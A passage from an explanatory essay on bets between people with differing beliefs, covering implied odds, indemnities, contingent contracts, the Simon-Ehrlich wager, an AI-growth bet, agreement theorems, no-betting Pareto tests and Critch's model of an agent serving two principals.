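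Ann won't bet nearly that much at those odds, but Bob can get her to bet more by offering better ones. If they keep adjusting the terms until neither wants to change the size of the bet, Bob will stake about $18,400 against Ann's $233,900. Those stakes imply a probability of 7.3%, more than twice Bob's own estimate and 73 times Ann's. Anyone who read the odds as a forecast would think the building far more dangerous than either Ann or Bob does.

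The odds also depend on how wealth is divided between the bettors, even when neither needs insurance. If Ann and Bob had nothing at stake in the building, the same calculation would make the implied probability the average of their estimates, weighted by wealth. That is 1.55% if they are equally rich, but about 0.4% if Ann has nine times as much as Bob. Her wealth would move the odds towards her estimate even if she knew nothing about the process.

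### Compensation without safety

A larger bet would cover Bob's whole loss. He pays Ann $10,000 now, and she gives him an indemnity, a promise to pay him the $1,000,000 he would lose if the accident happens. Both think this is a bargain. Ann has received $10,000 for a promise that she expects to cost her $1,000.

This promise, like full damages awarded by a court, raises Ann's expected loss to only $2,000, so she still doesn't buy the $10,000 safeguard. The danger therefore remains, although Bob is compensated. The promise lowers the probability at which she would buy the safeguard from 1% to 0.5%, so it would change her decision only if her estimate were between those figures.

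The indemnity may even prevent a purchase Ann and Bob would otherwise have made. Before it, they would together have paid up to $31,000 for a safeguard. Afterwards, Bob has no money at risk and so no reason to contribute, and Ann would pay at most $2,000.

Bob could have spent the same $10,000 on the safeguard. He expects a financial gain of $20,000 either way, but Ann gains $9,000 from the indemnity and only $1,000 from the safeguard, so she will steer him towards the indemnity. If a fire could also injure him, or burn things that money can't replace, he should insist on the safeguard.

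The smaller bet, $100,000 against $1,000, hardly affects Ann's precautions because it adds only $101 to what she expects a safeguard to save her. If she won, that would be weak evidence, like any other single run without an accident.

### Contracts that depend on the outcome

People often make bets inside agreements about something else. Negotiation researchers call such an agreement a contingent contract, because its terms depend on how an uncertain event turns out. In an example from the Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*, a builder says he can add a room in two months and the customer doubts it. The customer offers a 5% bonus for finishing on time and demands a 5% penalty for finishing late. Suppose the job costs $100,000, and the builder thinks he has a 90% chance of finishing on time while the customer thinks he has a 30% chance.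 The builder then expects the clause to earn him $4,000, and the customer expects it to save her $2,000.

Unlike Bob's bet with Ann, this one may change what happens, because the builder controls the schedule and now has $10,000 at stake. His response to the offer is also informative, since he will resist the penalty if he invented the two-month figure to win the job. *Financial risk and the burdens of contracts* describes a company that wanted an artist to spend a lot of time on a set of designs but offered her a royalty on each set sold. The paper points out that this offer suggested the company feared poor sales. The artist and the company settled on a fixed fee, which left the risk with the company but gave her no direct reward for extra effort.

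Guhan Subramanian of Harvard, quoted by the Program on Negotiation, warns that a sceptical homeowner may be misinformed and end up paying a bonus for work that would have finished on time anyway. Before offering a bonus clause, the customer should ask what the builder knows about his schedule that she doesn't.

Ann and Bob could use a contingent contract to get the safeguard installed. Ann might agree to install it at her own expense if a heat sensor ever passes a stated limit. Passing that limit is the trigger, the event that decides who owes what or which duty begins. If Ann puts the chance of this at 1%, her expected cost is at most $100, while Bob may think it very likely that she will have to install the safeguard. The contract would protect Bob only against accidents that give some warning first.

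People don't always think of such arrangements. Kray, Lind and Thompson (2005), in *It's a Bet!*, argued that negotiators are most likely to find them when they explore their differences as a problem to solve together. They expected less of this joint problem-solving when a negotiator's concern for the relationship was out of balance with the pressure to account for the result. They varied both factors in two experiments, and the results of both supported the prediction. In one, participants negotiated a deal that left room for joint gains, and the researchers recorded whether they built a contingent agreement and how much they gained in total. The other was a scenario study, which is weaker evidence than a negotiation because participants didn't have to reach a deal with anyone. By this account, a negotiator who answers to a demanding client and cares nothing for the other side may keep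 arguing about the forecast when she could bet on it.

### A bet on explosive growth

Most of the work in a serious bet goes into defining the event that decides who wins. In August 2026 five people agreed on terms for a bet about whether artificial intelligence will soon make the US economy grow at an unprecedented rate. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. The two sides staked $60,000 and $240,000 in total, so the odds are 4 to 1 against fast growth, which implies a probability of 20%.

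| Term | Dispute that it prevents |
|---|---|
| Fast growth means that, in some quarter up to the end of 2033, real output per person is at least 15% above its previous peak | What counts as explosive |
| The figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a US government agency | Whose statistics to use |
| The previous peak is the highest quarter recorded up to a year earlier | Whether a rebound from a recession counts |
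| Only human beings count as population | Whether AI systems belong in the figure for output per person |
| If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the agency's third estimate decides, and revisions after settlement change nothing | Whether a corrected figure reverses the result |
| The loser adds consumer price inflation since August 2026 | What a dollar promised in 2026 is worth at settlement |
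| A neutral arbiter rules on disputed or ambiguous cases | What happens if the agency abandons the series |

The recession clause matters because a bet on ordinary annual growth could pay the fast-growth side for a recovery that nobody would call explosive. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 in a slump and recovered to 104 within a year, it would have grown by 15.6% over that year but ended only 4% above its old peak.

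The arbiter is a weaker protection because the parties have put off choosing one. If a dispute arises, they will have to agree on an arbiter when each already knows which ruling he needs.

They also decided against escrow, in which a third party holds the stakes until the bet ends. The three direct bets that make up the total are commitments of honour, backed by reputation. Jeff Kaufman's *Long Term Bets* (jefftk, 2019) explains why people accept this. Bettors can rely on trust when the sum is small compared with how much they trust each other, and otherwise pay into a joint investment account, but that locks up the money. The Long Now Foundation runs a more formal service called Long Bets, which reviews the terms, resolves disagreements and gives the winnings to charity, but keeps half of the investment returns. Kaufman calculated that this amounts to a fee of about 41% on a thirty-year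 bet with $200 from each side.

Trust also affects the odds. Suppose one of the fast-growth bettors was certain to pay if he lost, but saw a one in four chance that his opponent would never pay. The bet would then be worth making only if he thought fast growth was at least 25% likely, instead of 20%.

The bet is about AI, but its trigger doesn't mention AI. The fast-growth side would win if output jumped by 15% for some other reason, and would lose if AI transformed medicine and science while output per person rose by 10% a year. We also can't infer much about what any of the five believes from the bet's break-even probability of 20%. By expected money alone, MacAskill should have taken the bet whether he thought the chance of fast growth was 21% or 90%.

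Official statistics make a precise trigger, but they may miss what the parties care about. The economist Bryan Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that doesn't rely on them. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if the world's real output in any year through 2044 is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Output counts even if the official figures leave it out, such as things that autonomous AI systems build in outer space, and Caplan himself estimates the total. The bet covers strange outcomes that the growth bet would miss, but a bettor would have to trust his opponent to accept it.

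### What ten years of metal prices proved

The best-known bet of this kind shows that the result may do little to settle the original dispute. The biologist Paul Ehrlich thought population growth would exhaust the planet's resources and drive up their prices, while the economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would bring prices down. In 1980 Ehrlich chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten), and the two men bet on the price of a basket holding $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more in 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) reports that all five metals became cheaper and that Ehrlich sent Simon $576.

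Many people took Ehrlich's loss as proof that scarcity is not a serious problem. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) tested that reading by running the same bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average return of 12.8%. The decade he bet on was among the fifteen worst for him. He would also have won most 25-year bets. However, the 99 periods overlap heavily and the data contain only ten separate decades, so the 61.6% figure is much less certain than it looks.

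Different choices of years, metals and amounts can change who wins. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, left out the war years and found that Simon would have won 69.9% of the time between 1900 and 2019. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the wager as a short sale, in which Simon in effect sold Ehrlich metals he would have to buy back ten years later. They concluded that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chose his metals and amounts carefully. In Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Simon is clearly ahead for the first 99 years of an imaginary bet made in 1900, but by 2024 only copper and nickel are cheaper than at the start.

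Even a fair test of one decade should have changed a careful observer's mind only a little. Pooley and Tupy found that Simon would have won in roughly 70% of decades, and Kiel and colleagues found roughly 38%. If those were his chances under two rival theories, his victory would be 1.8 times as likely under the first as under the second. Somebody who had thought the theories equally plausible should then go from 50% to about 65% confidence in the first.

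Wars, cartels and business cycles also move metal prices, and the two men were arguing about the long run. Our World in Data sides with Simon on different evidence. The prices of the five metals in recent decades were not very different from those in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year. But Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* points out that it is hard to bet on the long run because one of the bettors may die before the bet is settled.

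Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on a second bet. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet that fifteen trends would get worse over ten years, including global temperature, the area of tropical forest and the amount of farmland per person. Simon refused. He said it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and they had offered to bet on the condition of the track. He thought that human welfare would improve, and he did not accept that more carbon dioxide or less cropland per person would show otherwise. Trying to choose a trigger therefore revived the disagreement that the bet was supposed to settle.

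People can also bet on what a careful judge would conclude. In *Of arguments and wagers*, the LessWrong user paulfchristiano (2014) imagines two experts who want to convince a judge with little time. She asks them to bet on what she will think after hearing them out. If one refuses, she can consider the matter settled without listening. If both are confident enough to risk $200 to win $100, she can take the other side of each bet. She then collects $200 from the loser, pays $100 to the winner and keeps $100 for her time. This would settle long-run disputes sooner, although the verdict would be only as good as the judge. A commenter added that the odds would depend on which expert was richer or more willing to take risks.

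### Does refusing to bet show insincerity?

People have long used bets to challenge opponents they suspected of bluffing. In about 1651, chemical physicians, whom the established profession kept from teaching in the British schools, proposed taking 200 or 500 poor patients and dividing them by lot. Each side would treat half, and they would count the funerals to settle a wager of 300 florins. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, revives the idea by asking scientists to "put up or shut up", backing their claims with at least token bets. He imagines Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists dismissed, offering 1 to 4 odds on it. Wegener would have been claiming at least a 20% chance of being right, and opponents who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or leave that figure unchallenged.

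On the blog Econlib (2010), a reader objected that such a challenge was unconvincing because a few hundred dollars meant nothing to a well-paid academic, and said he would take $25,000 seriously. Caplan answered that if such sums meant nothing, people would accept his bets readily, but he struggled to find anyone who would risk $100. He thought people who bet were also staking their reputations, and that many feared what their spouses would say. Another reader pointed out that a bet at even odds shows only that the bettor thinks he has about an even chance, and said that somebody who is really confident should offer five to one.

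People can also make small bets just to look confident. As paulfchristiano notes, an expert who badly wants to convince a judge will accept a slightly unfavourable bet if it costs only a few cents.

Refusals are harder to interpret than acceptances. Caplan estimated that small stakes deterred more than 95% of the people who disagreed with him. Suppose the figure was 95%, half of those people were bluffing, and every bluffer refused. Then 90% of the sincere people would have refused too, and a refusal would raise the chance that someone was bluffing only from 50% to about 53%.

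Sincere people refuse bets for many reasons. Most of the wealthy bank clients in the experiment by Barberis and colleagues turned down a favourable gamble even though there was nothing to disagree about. A person may also take the offer of a bet as evidence against their own view. One reader of *Of arguments and wagers* wrote that if he were 99% sure of something he still wouldn't offer 80 to 1 on it, because anyone willing to take the other side would probably know something he had missed. Economists have formalised this suspicion in no-trade theorems, which give conditions under which rational people would not bet against each other.

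We learn more from Ann's acceptance than from Bob's. With $1,250,000 and Bernoulli's curve, she should risk $100,000 to win $1,000 only if she thinks the accident is less than about 0.16% likely, because a fire would already have taken most of her money. Bob would be buying insurance, and should accept if he thinks the accident is more than about 0.24% likely, so his acceptance is only weak evidence that he believes his 3%. If Ann accepts, Bob has good reason to think her optimism is genuine, but if she declines, she may still believe her 0.1% and be short of money.

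### Rewarding the accident

Bob wins the bet if the building burns. He has $1,000,000 of his own to lose, so he won't start a fire to collect $100,000. But if a passer-by with nothing in the building had made the same bet with Ann, he would be $101,000 better off with a fire than without one. That would give him a reason to start one, which almost anyone can do. Simon and Ehrlich did not have this problem, because they could not move the world price of copper.

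Insurance law developed a rule against this after abuses of marine insurance. According to a legal history on i-law, people used to take out marine policies without having to own, or prove they owned, any share of the ship or cargo. This made it easier to lose ships fraudulently and to carry on illegal trades, and it let people gamble on voyages in which they had no stake. Parliament prohibited such policies in 1745. The *Life Assurance Act 1774* extended the principle to insurance on people's lives and on other events, though not to genuine insurance on ships and goods. It requires the insured person to have an "insurable interest", meaning roughly that they stand to lose if the event happens, and it limits the payment to the value of that interest.

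The limit matters because an owner can have a motive for arson too. If Bob insured his $1,000,000 of property for $1,500,000, a fire would make him $500,000 richer. Mondaq's *What's it to you* explains that, since the Gambling Act 2005 came into effect, many English indemnity policies may be valid without an insurable interest. The holder can still recover only what he has lost, which prevents most of the old abuses.

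Ann's indemnity meets this standard, because it would pay Bob for his $1,000,000 loss and no more. But it leaves him with no financial reason to prevent a fire, and he may stop keeping his paint away from her wall. If she covered only 90% of the loss, he would still have $100,000 at risk, which would give him a reason to keep the paint away.

A rule of insurable interest also excludes some people whose bets would be informative. The well-informed engineer with no stake in the building, for example, could not insure against an accident there. Ann and Bob would have learned more about the danger from her willingness to pay for such a policy than from Bob's purchase, since she would have had no loss of her own to cover.

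## Do both sides really gain when they bet on different beliefs?

When Ann stakes $100,000 against Bob's $1,000, their expected gains add up to $2,929. That total exists only in their forecasts, because when the bet is settled, one of them will lose exactly what the other wins. Economists have two reasons to doubt such gains. Rational people who know each other's estimates perhaps shouldn't keep disagreeing, and even if they do, their willingness to bet may not show that the bet is good for both.

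### Agreeing to disagree

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people reason perfectly and start from the same prior, their current estimates must be equal whenever those estimates are common knowledge. Their prior is the set of probabilities they held before taking in their separate evidence. The estimates are common knowledge if both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

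Suppose Ann's process uses one of four valves, all equally likely, and valves 1 and 4 are faulty. Ann and Bob each run a private test that narrows down which valve is in use. The valves that a person's test has not ruled out make up that person's information set.

| Valve in place | Faulty? | Ann's information set | Bob's information set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | No | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
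| 3 | No | 3 or 4 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 or 4 | 4 |

Suppose it is valve 1. Ann puts the chance of a fault at one in two, and Bob puts it at one in three. When they share their estimates, Bob learns nothing from Ann's, because she would have given the same one whatever her test showed. Bob's estimate only tells Ann that it isn't valve 4, which she already knew. They still disagree after hearing each other's estimates.

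Bob's announcement has still made it common knowledge that the valve isn't number 4. If Ann's test had pointed to 3 or 4, she would now know that it was 3 and drop her estimate to zero. When she repeats "one in two" instead, Bob can infer that it is valve 1 or 2, and he changes his estimate to one in two as well. Their estimates are now equal and, for the first time, both common knowledge, but they are not especially accurate, since the valve is faulty.

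The general proof relies on averaging. If Ann's estimate is common knowledge, she would have reached the same figure from every information set that remains possible, so her prior must give the fault that same probability over all the remaining possibilities together. Bob's prior must likewise match his figure over the same possibilities. If they have the same prior, their figures are therefore equal. Later work showed that estimates that are very nearly common knowledge can differ only slightly.

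### Why a willing counterparty is evidence

In 1982, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended this reasoning to trade with their no-trade theorem. If people share a prior and have already made every trade worth making for other reasons, such as insurance, new private information cannot lead to another trade that they all want.

Suppose that before either of them has announced anything, Bob offers Ann a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if the valve is faulty. Given their test results, the ticket is worth $50 to Ann and about $33 to Bob, so they both seem to gain. But Bob would offer it at that price only if he had ruled out valve 4. If Ann's test had shown 3 or 4, she could infer from his offer that it was valve 3 and that the ticket was worthless. So she will buy only if her test showed 1 or 2. Bob can work this out too. If she is willing to buy, the ticket is worth $50, and he should not sell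 it for $40.

The same reasoning applies to the bet on the accident. Suppose Bob thinks Ann is five times as likely to offer him 100 to 1 when no accident is coming as when one is. Her offer should then lower his estimate of the chance of an accident from 3% to about 0.6%. The bet breaks even at 0.99%, so he should turn it down. The same is true for any factor above about 3.1. Bob can reasonably keep his estimate at 3% only if he thinks that Ann has no evidence he lacks, or that he has already allowed for it.

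The theorem also requires people to update their beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) gives an example in which public news leaves two traders with different beliefs. Each starts with five units of a good in each of three possible situations. They then trade so that one has 5.30 units in the second situation and 4.81 in each of the others, while the other trader has 4.70 in the second and 5.19 in each of the others. Both prefer this to what they started with, although the total is still ten units in every situation and neither had any risk to insure against.

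### Can rational people start from different priors?

Ann and Bob have told each other their figures and still want to bet. They may be bluffing, reasoning badly, or betting for fun. If none of these is true, they must have started from different priors. Other theorists have proved that, in Aumann's setting, people who share a prior cannot have common knowledge that they all expect to profit from a bet.

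Game theorists often assume a common prior, which Bonanno's (2015) textbook calls Harsanyi consistency, or like-mindedness. The argument for it is that anything that could justify a difference of opinion counts as evidence. If Ann is an optimist because she has worked with many such processes and never seen a fire, she can tell Bob so. Once they have shared all such evidence, any remaining difference is an accident of temperament, and Ann has no obvious reason to trust her own temperament more than Bob's.

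The argument against it is that people need a prior to interpret evidence, and no rule of reason picks out the correct one. The axioms of probability permit both 0.1% and 3%. Even a decision to meet halfway would depend on a prior view about whose temperament was more reliable. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, cite Stephen Morris's 1995 survey of the arguments that rational people may have different priors, much as they have different attitudes to risk. They add that economics offers little guidance on how people form priors. They themselves attribute disagreement mainly to mistakes, such as overconfidence, which makes people overreact to whichever piece of news they happened to notice.

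The dispute matters most for new technologies, because most reasonable priors eventually converge when there is a long record. But even if both priors are perfectly rational, they cannot both give the right odds for a bet. The fact that Ann and Bob may reasonably disagree therefore does not show that both gain.

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and they usually consider such changes clearly good. Ann and Bob's bet is a Pareto improvement by their own estimates. But the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", because the parties approve of the same thing for reasons that cannot all be true.

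Two men agree to a duel because each expects to kill the other. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) cites this example from earlier work to show how opposed tastes and opposed beliefs can cancel out and leave a false consensus. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a voting example. Some voters want to amend a constitution and others don't, and each camp believes that more than two thirds of the electorate is on its side. Everyone therefore supports requiring a two-thirds majority, although this rule will disappoint at least one camp.

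Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two trades to show what is wrong with bets on different beliefs. In one, a person who would give two bananas for an apple swaps fruit with someone who would give two apples for a banana. In the other, two people each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One gives this a probability of two thirds and the other gives it one third, so each expects to end up with about $1.33. The mathematics of the two trades is identical, but the two forecasts of the oil price cannot both be right. An onlooker therefore has good reason to think that at least one of the bettors is making a mistake, but no reason to talk either person out of the fruit swap, since nobody can be wrong about liking apples.

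### The no-betting test

Gilboa and his co-authors propose a stricter standard than ordinary Pareto improvement. A change passes their no-betting test if everyone affected prefers it given their own beliefs, and if they would also all prefer it under at least one shared probability. Nobody has to believe that probability. It only shows that the deal could make sense to everyone without anyone being mistaken.

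In their example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will earn $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is only 30%, but he puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit. By his estimate he gains 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million on average. The deal passes the test because it doesn't depend on their disagreement. Any shared probability above one in six would make it attractive to both.

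Ann and Bob's bet does depend on their disagreement. At a shared probability *p*, Ann's expected gain is $1,000 − $101,000*p*, and Bob's is the same amount with the opposite sign. At 1%, she expects to lose $10 and he expects to gain $10. No value of *p* makes both figures positive, so the bet fails the test. Gilboa and colleagues prove that the same is true of any bet between people who faced no risk beforehand, even if they dislike risk. They also prove that trades that fail the test leave people open to exploitation. Someone who knew the traders' attitudes to risk, but not their beliefs, could use such a trade to design a bet that the traders would accept even if they had faced no risk beforehand, and could keep a fee whatever happened.

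Insurance can benefit both sides even when they agree on the probability of a loss. Suppose Ann is enormously rich, Bob owns $1,250,000, and Ann promises to cover Bob's possible $1,000,000 loss for $10,000. If both put the probability of the loss at 0.8%, the promise costs Ann about $8,000 on average and is worth almost $16,000 to Bob on Bernoulli's logarithmic utility curve. Both gain because the risk moves to someone who can bear it more easily. If both were so rich that only expected money mattered, the same promise would be a pure bet, and they could not both gain at any shared probability.

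Suppose Bob pays Ann $20,000 to install the safeguard, which costs her $10,000. At a shared probability *p*, Ann gains $10,000 + $1,000,000*p* and Bob gains $1,000,000*p* − $20,000. Ann's gain is always positive and Bob's is positive whenever *p* is above 2%, so the paid precaution passes the test.

But this does not prove that the safeguard is worth buying. If Ann's 0.1% is right, Bob has paid $20,000 for protection worth $1,000, and together they have spent $10,000 to prevent an expected loss of $2,000. The shared probabilities that justify the deal are also all above 1%, where Ann would have bought the safeguard for her own protection and Bob need not have paid her. The test does not account for this because it compares the deal only with having no safeguard. A price of $9,500 is easier to defend, because at a shared probability of 0.98% both would gain and Ann would still be unwilling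 to buy the safeguard alone.

Gilboa and his co-authors accept any shared probability, including one outside the range between the parties' own estimates. They reason that if one party must be wrong, both may be. They recognise that somebody could exploit this by adding to the description of a bet an outcome that neither party thinks possible, in which the deal brings everyone eternal bliss. The bet would then pass the test. A judge applying the test would therefore have to settle which outcomes to consider before looking at any probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may also be too narrow for people who have no single probability in mind.

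Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, consider a more demanding rule, under which everyone must gain according to each party's beliefs. No payment for Ann's safeguard could satisfy it. At her estimate of 0.1%, the device costs the two of them $8,000 more than it saves, so at least one of them would be worse off at any price. If her estimate were 0.6%, a payment of $5,000 would satisfy the rule, since both would gain at 0.6% and at 3%. The rule would therefore exclude paid precautions whenever one side thinks the precaution costs the two of them more than it saves, which is when Bob most needs to pay.

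### Testing every belief in between

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong begin with an argument between the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson over what was inside a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure it was natural down, and Wilson was 90% sure it was an artificial filling. They bet $100, and since they had to cut the pillow open to find out, they agreed that the winner would buy a new one for $50. Each expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35. Yet together they were certain to lose $50, whatever was inside the pillow.

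A planner can see that this bet is wasteful without knowing anything about pillows. The belief-neutral criterion generalises this idea. The planner evaluates the arrangements using the same probability for everybody, repeats this for every probability between the parties' own estimates, and calls one arrangement better than another only if it does at least as well at all of these probabilities and better at one or more. In a simple version, the planner adds up everyone's expected benefit with equal weights. In another version, which needs no weights, the planner checks at each probability whether some other arrangement would help somebody without hurting anybody.

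If Ann and Bob care only about expected money, their bet leaves their combined expected money unchanged, whatever probability is used to calculate it. The bet becomes belief-neutral inferior if they pay a lawyer $500 to write it down. If they dislike risk and are equally rich, it is belief-neutral inferior even without the lawyer, because it makes their wealth more unequal without increasing the total. The no-betting test cannot rank "no bet" above "bet", because Ann and Bob both prefer the bet, and a change fails that test if the people affected oppose it.

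The belief-neutral criterion gives no answer about the safeguard, which costs $10,000 and saves Ann and Bob $2,000,000*p* on average. That is a net loss of $8,000 at Ann's 0.1% and a net gain of $50,000 at Bob's 3%. The price Bob pays is irrelevant, because it only moves money between them. The paper by Brunnermeier and colleagues has a similar case. If Wilson had thought the pillow was probably poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow was worth $100 to the public, opening it would have been a loss by one man's belief and a gain by the other's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene when the criterion gives no ranking. On that advice, Ann and Bob should be free to make their deal.

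The criterion does give an answer when both estimates are above 0.5%, the level at which the safeguard is worth its price to the two of them together. If Ann's estimate were 0.6%, a landlord could require the safeguard without deciding who was right, even though she would not have bought it herself. Narrowing a disagreement can therefore be useful in practice even when the two sides will never fully agree.

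However, closer estimates are not always safer. Suppose three horses ran a race, and one person knows that horse 1 lost while another knows that horse 2 lost. Each gives horse 3 an even chance, so both are indifferent between betting on it and betting against it. Together, they know enough to conclude that it won. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses this problem, which Mongin and Marcus Pivato named complementary ignorance. Even if Ann and Bob both said 1%, they might have good reason to share what they know before deciding on the safeguard.

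### Why respect people's own beliefs?

Some people would object that Ann and Bob are adults betting their own money and don't need an economist's permission. If we let people choose fruit by their own tastes, perhaps we should let them choose bets by their own beliefs. This objection is strongest if a person's probabilities are just part of a mathematical description of her choices, a view associated with Leonard Savage's work on decision theory. Bob's 3% would then be no more open to correction than a liking for bananas.

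Gilboa and his co-authors think this view is coherent but doesn't fit how people use probabilities. Somebody planning to retire to Greenland would ask an expert how warm it will be in twenty years, but not whether to enjoy warmth. People also criticise one another for wishful thinking, and in doing so they assume that some probabilities are better than others. This seems right about Ann and Bob, who would both change their estimates if they saw the records of a thousand similar processes.

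A better argument for leaving them alone is that nobody else is known to have the right figure. Brunnermeier and his co-authors accept that their criterion is paternalistic. They would use it only where the planner has evidence that beliefs are distorted, and not to judge one person's investment on its own. One example they give of such evidence is that people who invest heavily in their own employers or closely related companies tend to lose money by it. These people can't be investing as a form of insurance, because the investments concentrate their risk, and their losses make it unlikely that they are acting on superior knowledge. A single bet between two neighbours provides no comparable evidence.

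Bets can also have benefits that aren't counted in the parties' total winnings. The men with the pillow may have enjoyed their bet. The hope of profit can also lead someone to do research that would otherwise not happen, and others may learn from the results. If Ann spent a month testing her process before staking $100,000 on it, Bob might gain more from the test results than he could from the bet.

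The case for respecting beliefs is much weaker when people bet with other people's money. Gilboa and his co-authors would find it troubling if a pension fund offered its members half the market's return because it had adopted an unusually hopeful forecast. They imagine a regulator asking a fund and a bank to produce one probability at which both would gain from a large trade. Neither would have to reveal its real beliefs, which makes the check easier to carry out. For private bets, it seems enough to let the parties bet if they wish, while recognizing that their agreement alone does not show that the bet creates anything of value.

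### One agent for two principals

So far Ann and Bob have acted separately. They might instead hire a manager, or buy a machine, to run the building for both of them. A manager is efficient if no other plan would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. If Ann and Bob shared beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that any efficient manager would pursue a weighted sum of their interests, with fixed weights.

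Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that when people's beliefs differ, a robot that gives fixed weights to their utilities can leave them all expecting less than they could get. In his example, two people own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. One is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and the other is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Critch shows that no robot with fixed weights can give both of them an expected 27.

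The weights change because of the way that expectations add up. An efficient plan, made in advance, maximises a weighted sum of Ann's expected benefit by Ann's beliefs and Bob's expected benefit by Bob's beliefs. Suppose the weights are equal. What the manager does after an accident counts towards Ann's expectation only in proportion to the 0.1% chance that she gave it, and towards Bob's in proportion to his 3%. In that event the plan therefore maximises

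½ × 0.001 × (Ann's benefit) + ½ × 0.03 × (Bob's benefit),

which gives Bob 30 times Ann's weight. If the process runs safely, the probabilities are 99.9% and 97%, and the weights barely move, to about 50.7% for Ann and 49.3% for Bob. Ann would need the same 79 safe runs that favour her view by ten to one to gain ten times Bob's weight.

In general, the theorem multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that he or she gave to everything the agent has observed, given the agent's own actions. If the manager had installed a perfect safeguard, both principals would have been certain that no accident would follow, so a safe run would leave the weights unchanged. A rational person uses the same calculation to shift confidence between two theories. But after an accident, the manager starts to put Bob's interests ahead of Ann's, as well as coming to trust his forecasts.

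In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) compare giving more influence to the side that predicted events more accurately to settling a bet. They suggest that contracts between people with different beliefs will tend to contain such bets, and that making them explicit might help negotiators reach agreement. Suppose optimists and pessimists set up a safety board with equal votes. Both sides could expect to do better under a charter that moved votes towards whichever side had predicted events more accurately. The same would be true of an AI system shared by a family, a group of companies or two nations. Critch hopes that rival nations will be more willing to own a powerful system jointly, and less inclined to race to build separate ones, if the shared system takes account of their different expectations.

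However, the plan is efficient only in the ordinary sense, which permits spurious unanimity. The cake bet fails the no-betting test because both people could gain from it only if the chance of red were above two thirds and below one third at once, which is impossible. The bet is also belief-neutral inferior if their benefits count equally, because sharing the cake produces a total benefit of 40, while giving it all to one person produces 30, whatever colour the cake is. People who accept Mongin's objection should therefore hesitate to build Critch's rule into an institution that is supposed to look after everyone.

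Ann and Bob could instead use a manager that starts from the average of their estimates, relies increasingly on whichever of them predicts better, and always counts their losses equally. Before the first run, this manager and Critch's would make the same choice about a safeguard, because both would value it at $31,000, the most that Ann and Bob together would pay for it. After an accident, both managers would give Bob's warnings much more weight, but only Critch's would neglect Ann's repairs to complete Bob's. Ann and Bob might each have preferred Critch's manager beforehand, because each expected to be the one it would favor.

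The loser may also refuse to honour the arrangement. After an accident, Ann would have lost $1,000,000 and would have about 3% of the say in a building she had agreed to run on equal terms. Critch and Russell note that such a contract works only if the parties still uphold it after its hidden bets are decided. A shared machine might follow the plan when a human manager would relent, but Ann could still try to switch it off or replace it.

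The theorem also assumes that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and still disagree. Aumann's theorem rules this out for perfect reasoners with a common prior, so the rule applies only where priors differ or somebody reasons badly. If Bob knows something that Ann doesn't, Critch suggests that she might trade some of her weight for the information. He also warns that people may misstate their beliefs when those beliefs will determine how much a machine does for them. Efficiency alone doesn't make an arrangement fair, since a machine that served only Ann would also satisfy the theorem. Ann and Bob would still have to bargain over the starting weights, and each would compare any offer with what they could get by hiring their own manager.

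## How can anyone bet on a disaster that would leave no one to collect?

Ann and Bob's bet works only if Bob survives the accident to collect Ann's money. If the accident would kill them both, he could never collect, so Ann could promise him a billion dollars at no risk.

They can still bet if Ann pays first. She gives Bob $1,000 today, and he promises to repay $2,000 in four years if they are both alive. If the accident happens, Bob has at least had the use of $1,000. If it doesn't, Ann gets her money back plus $1,000.

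### Four prepaid bets

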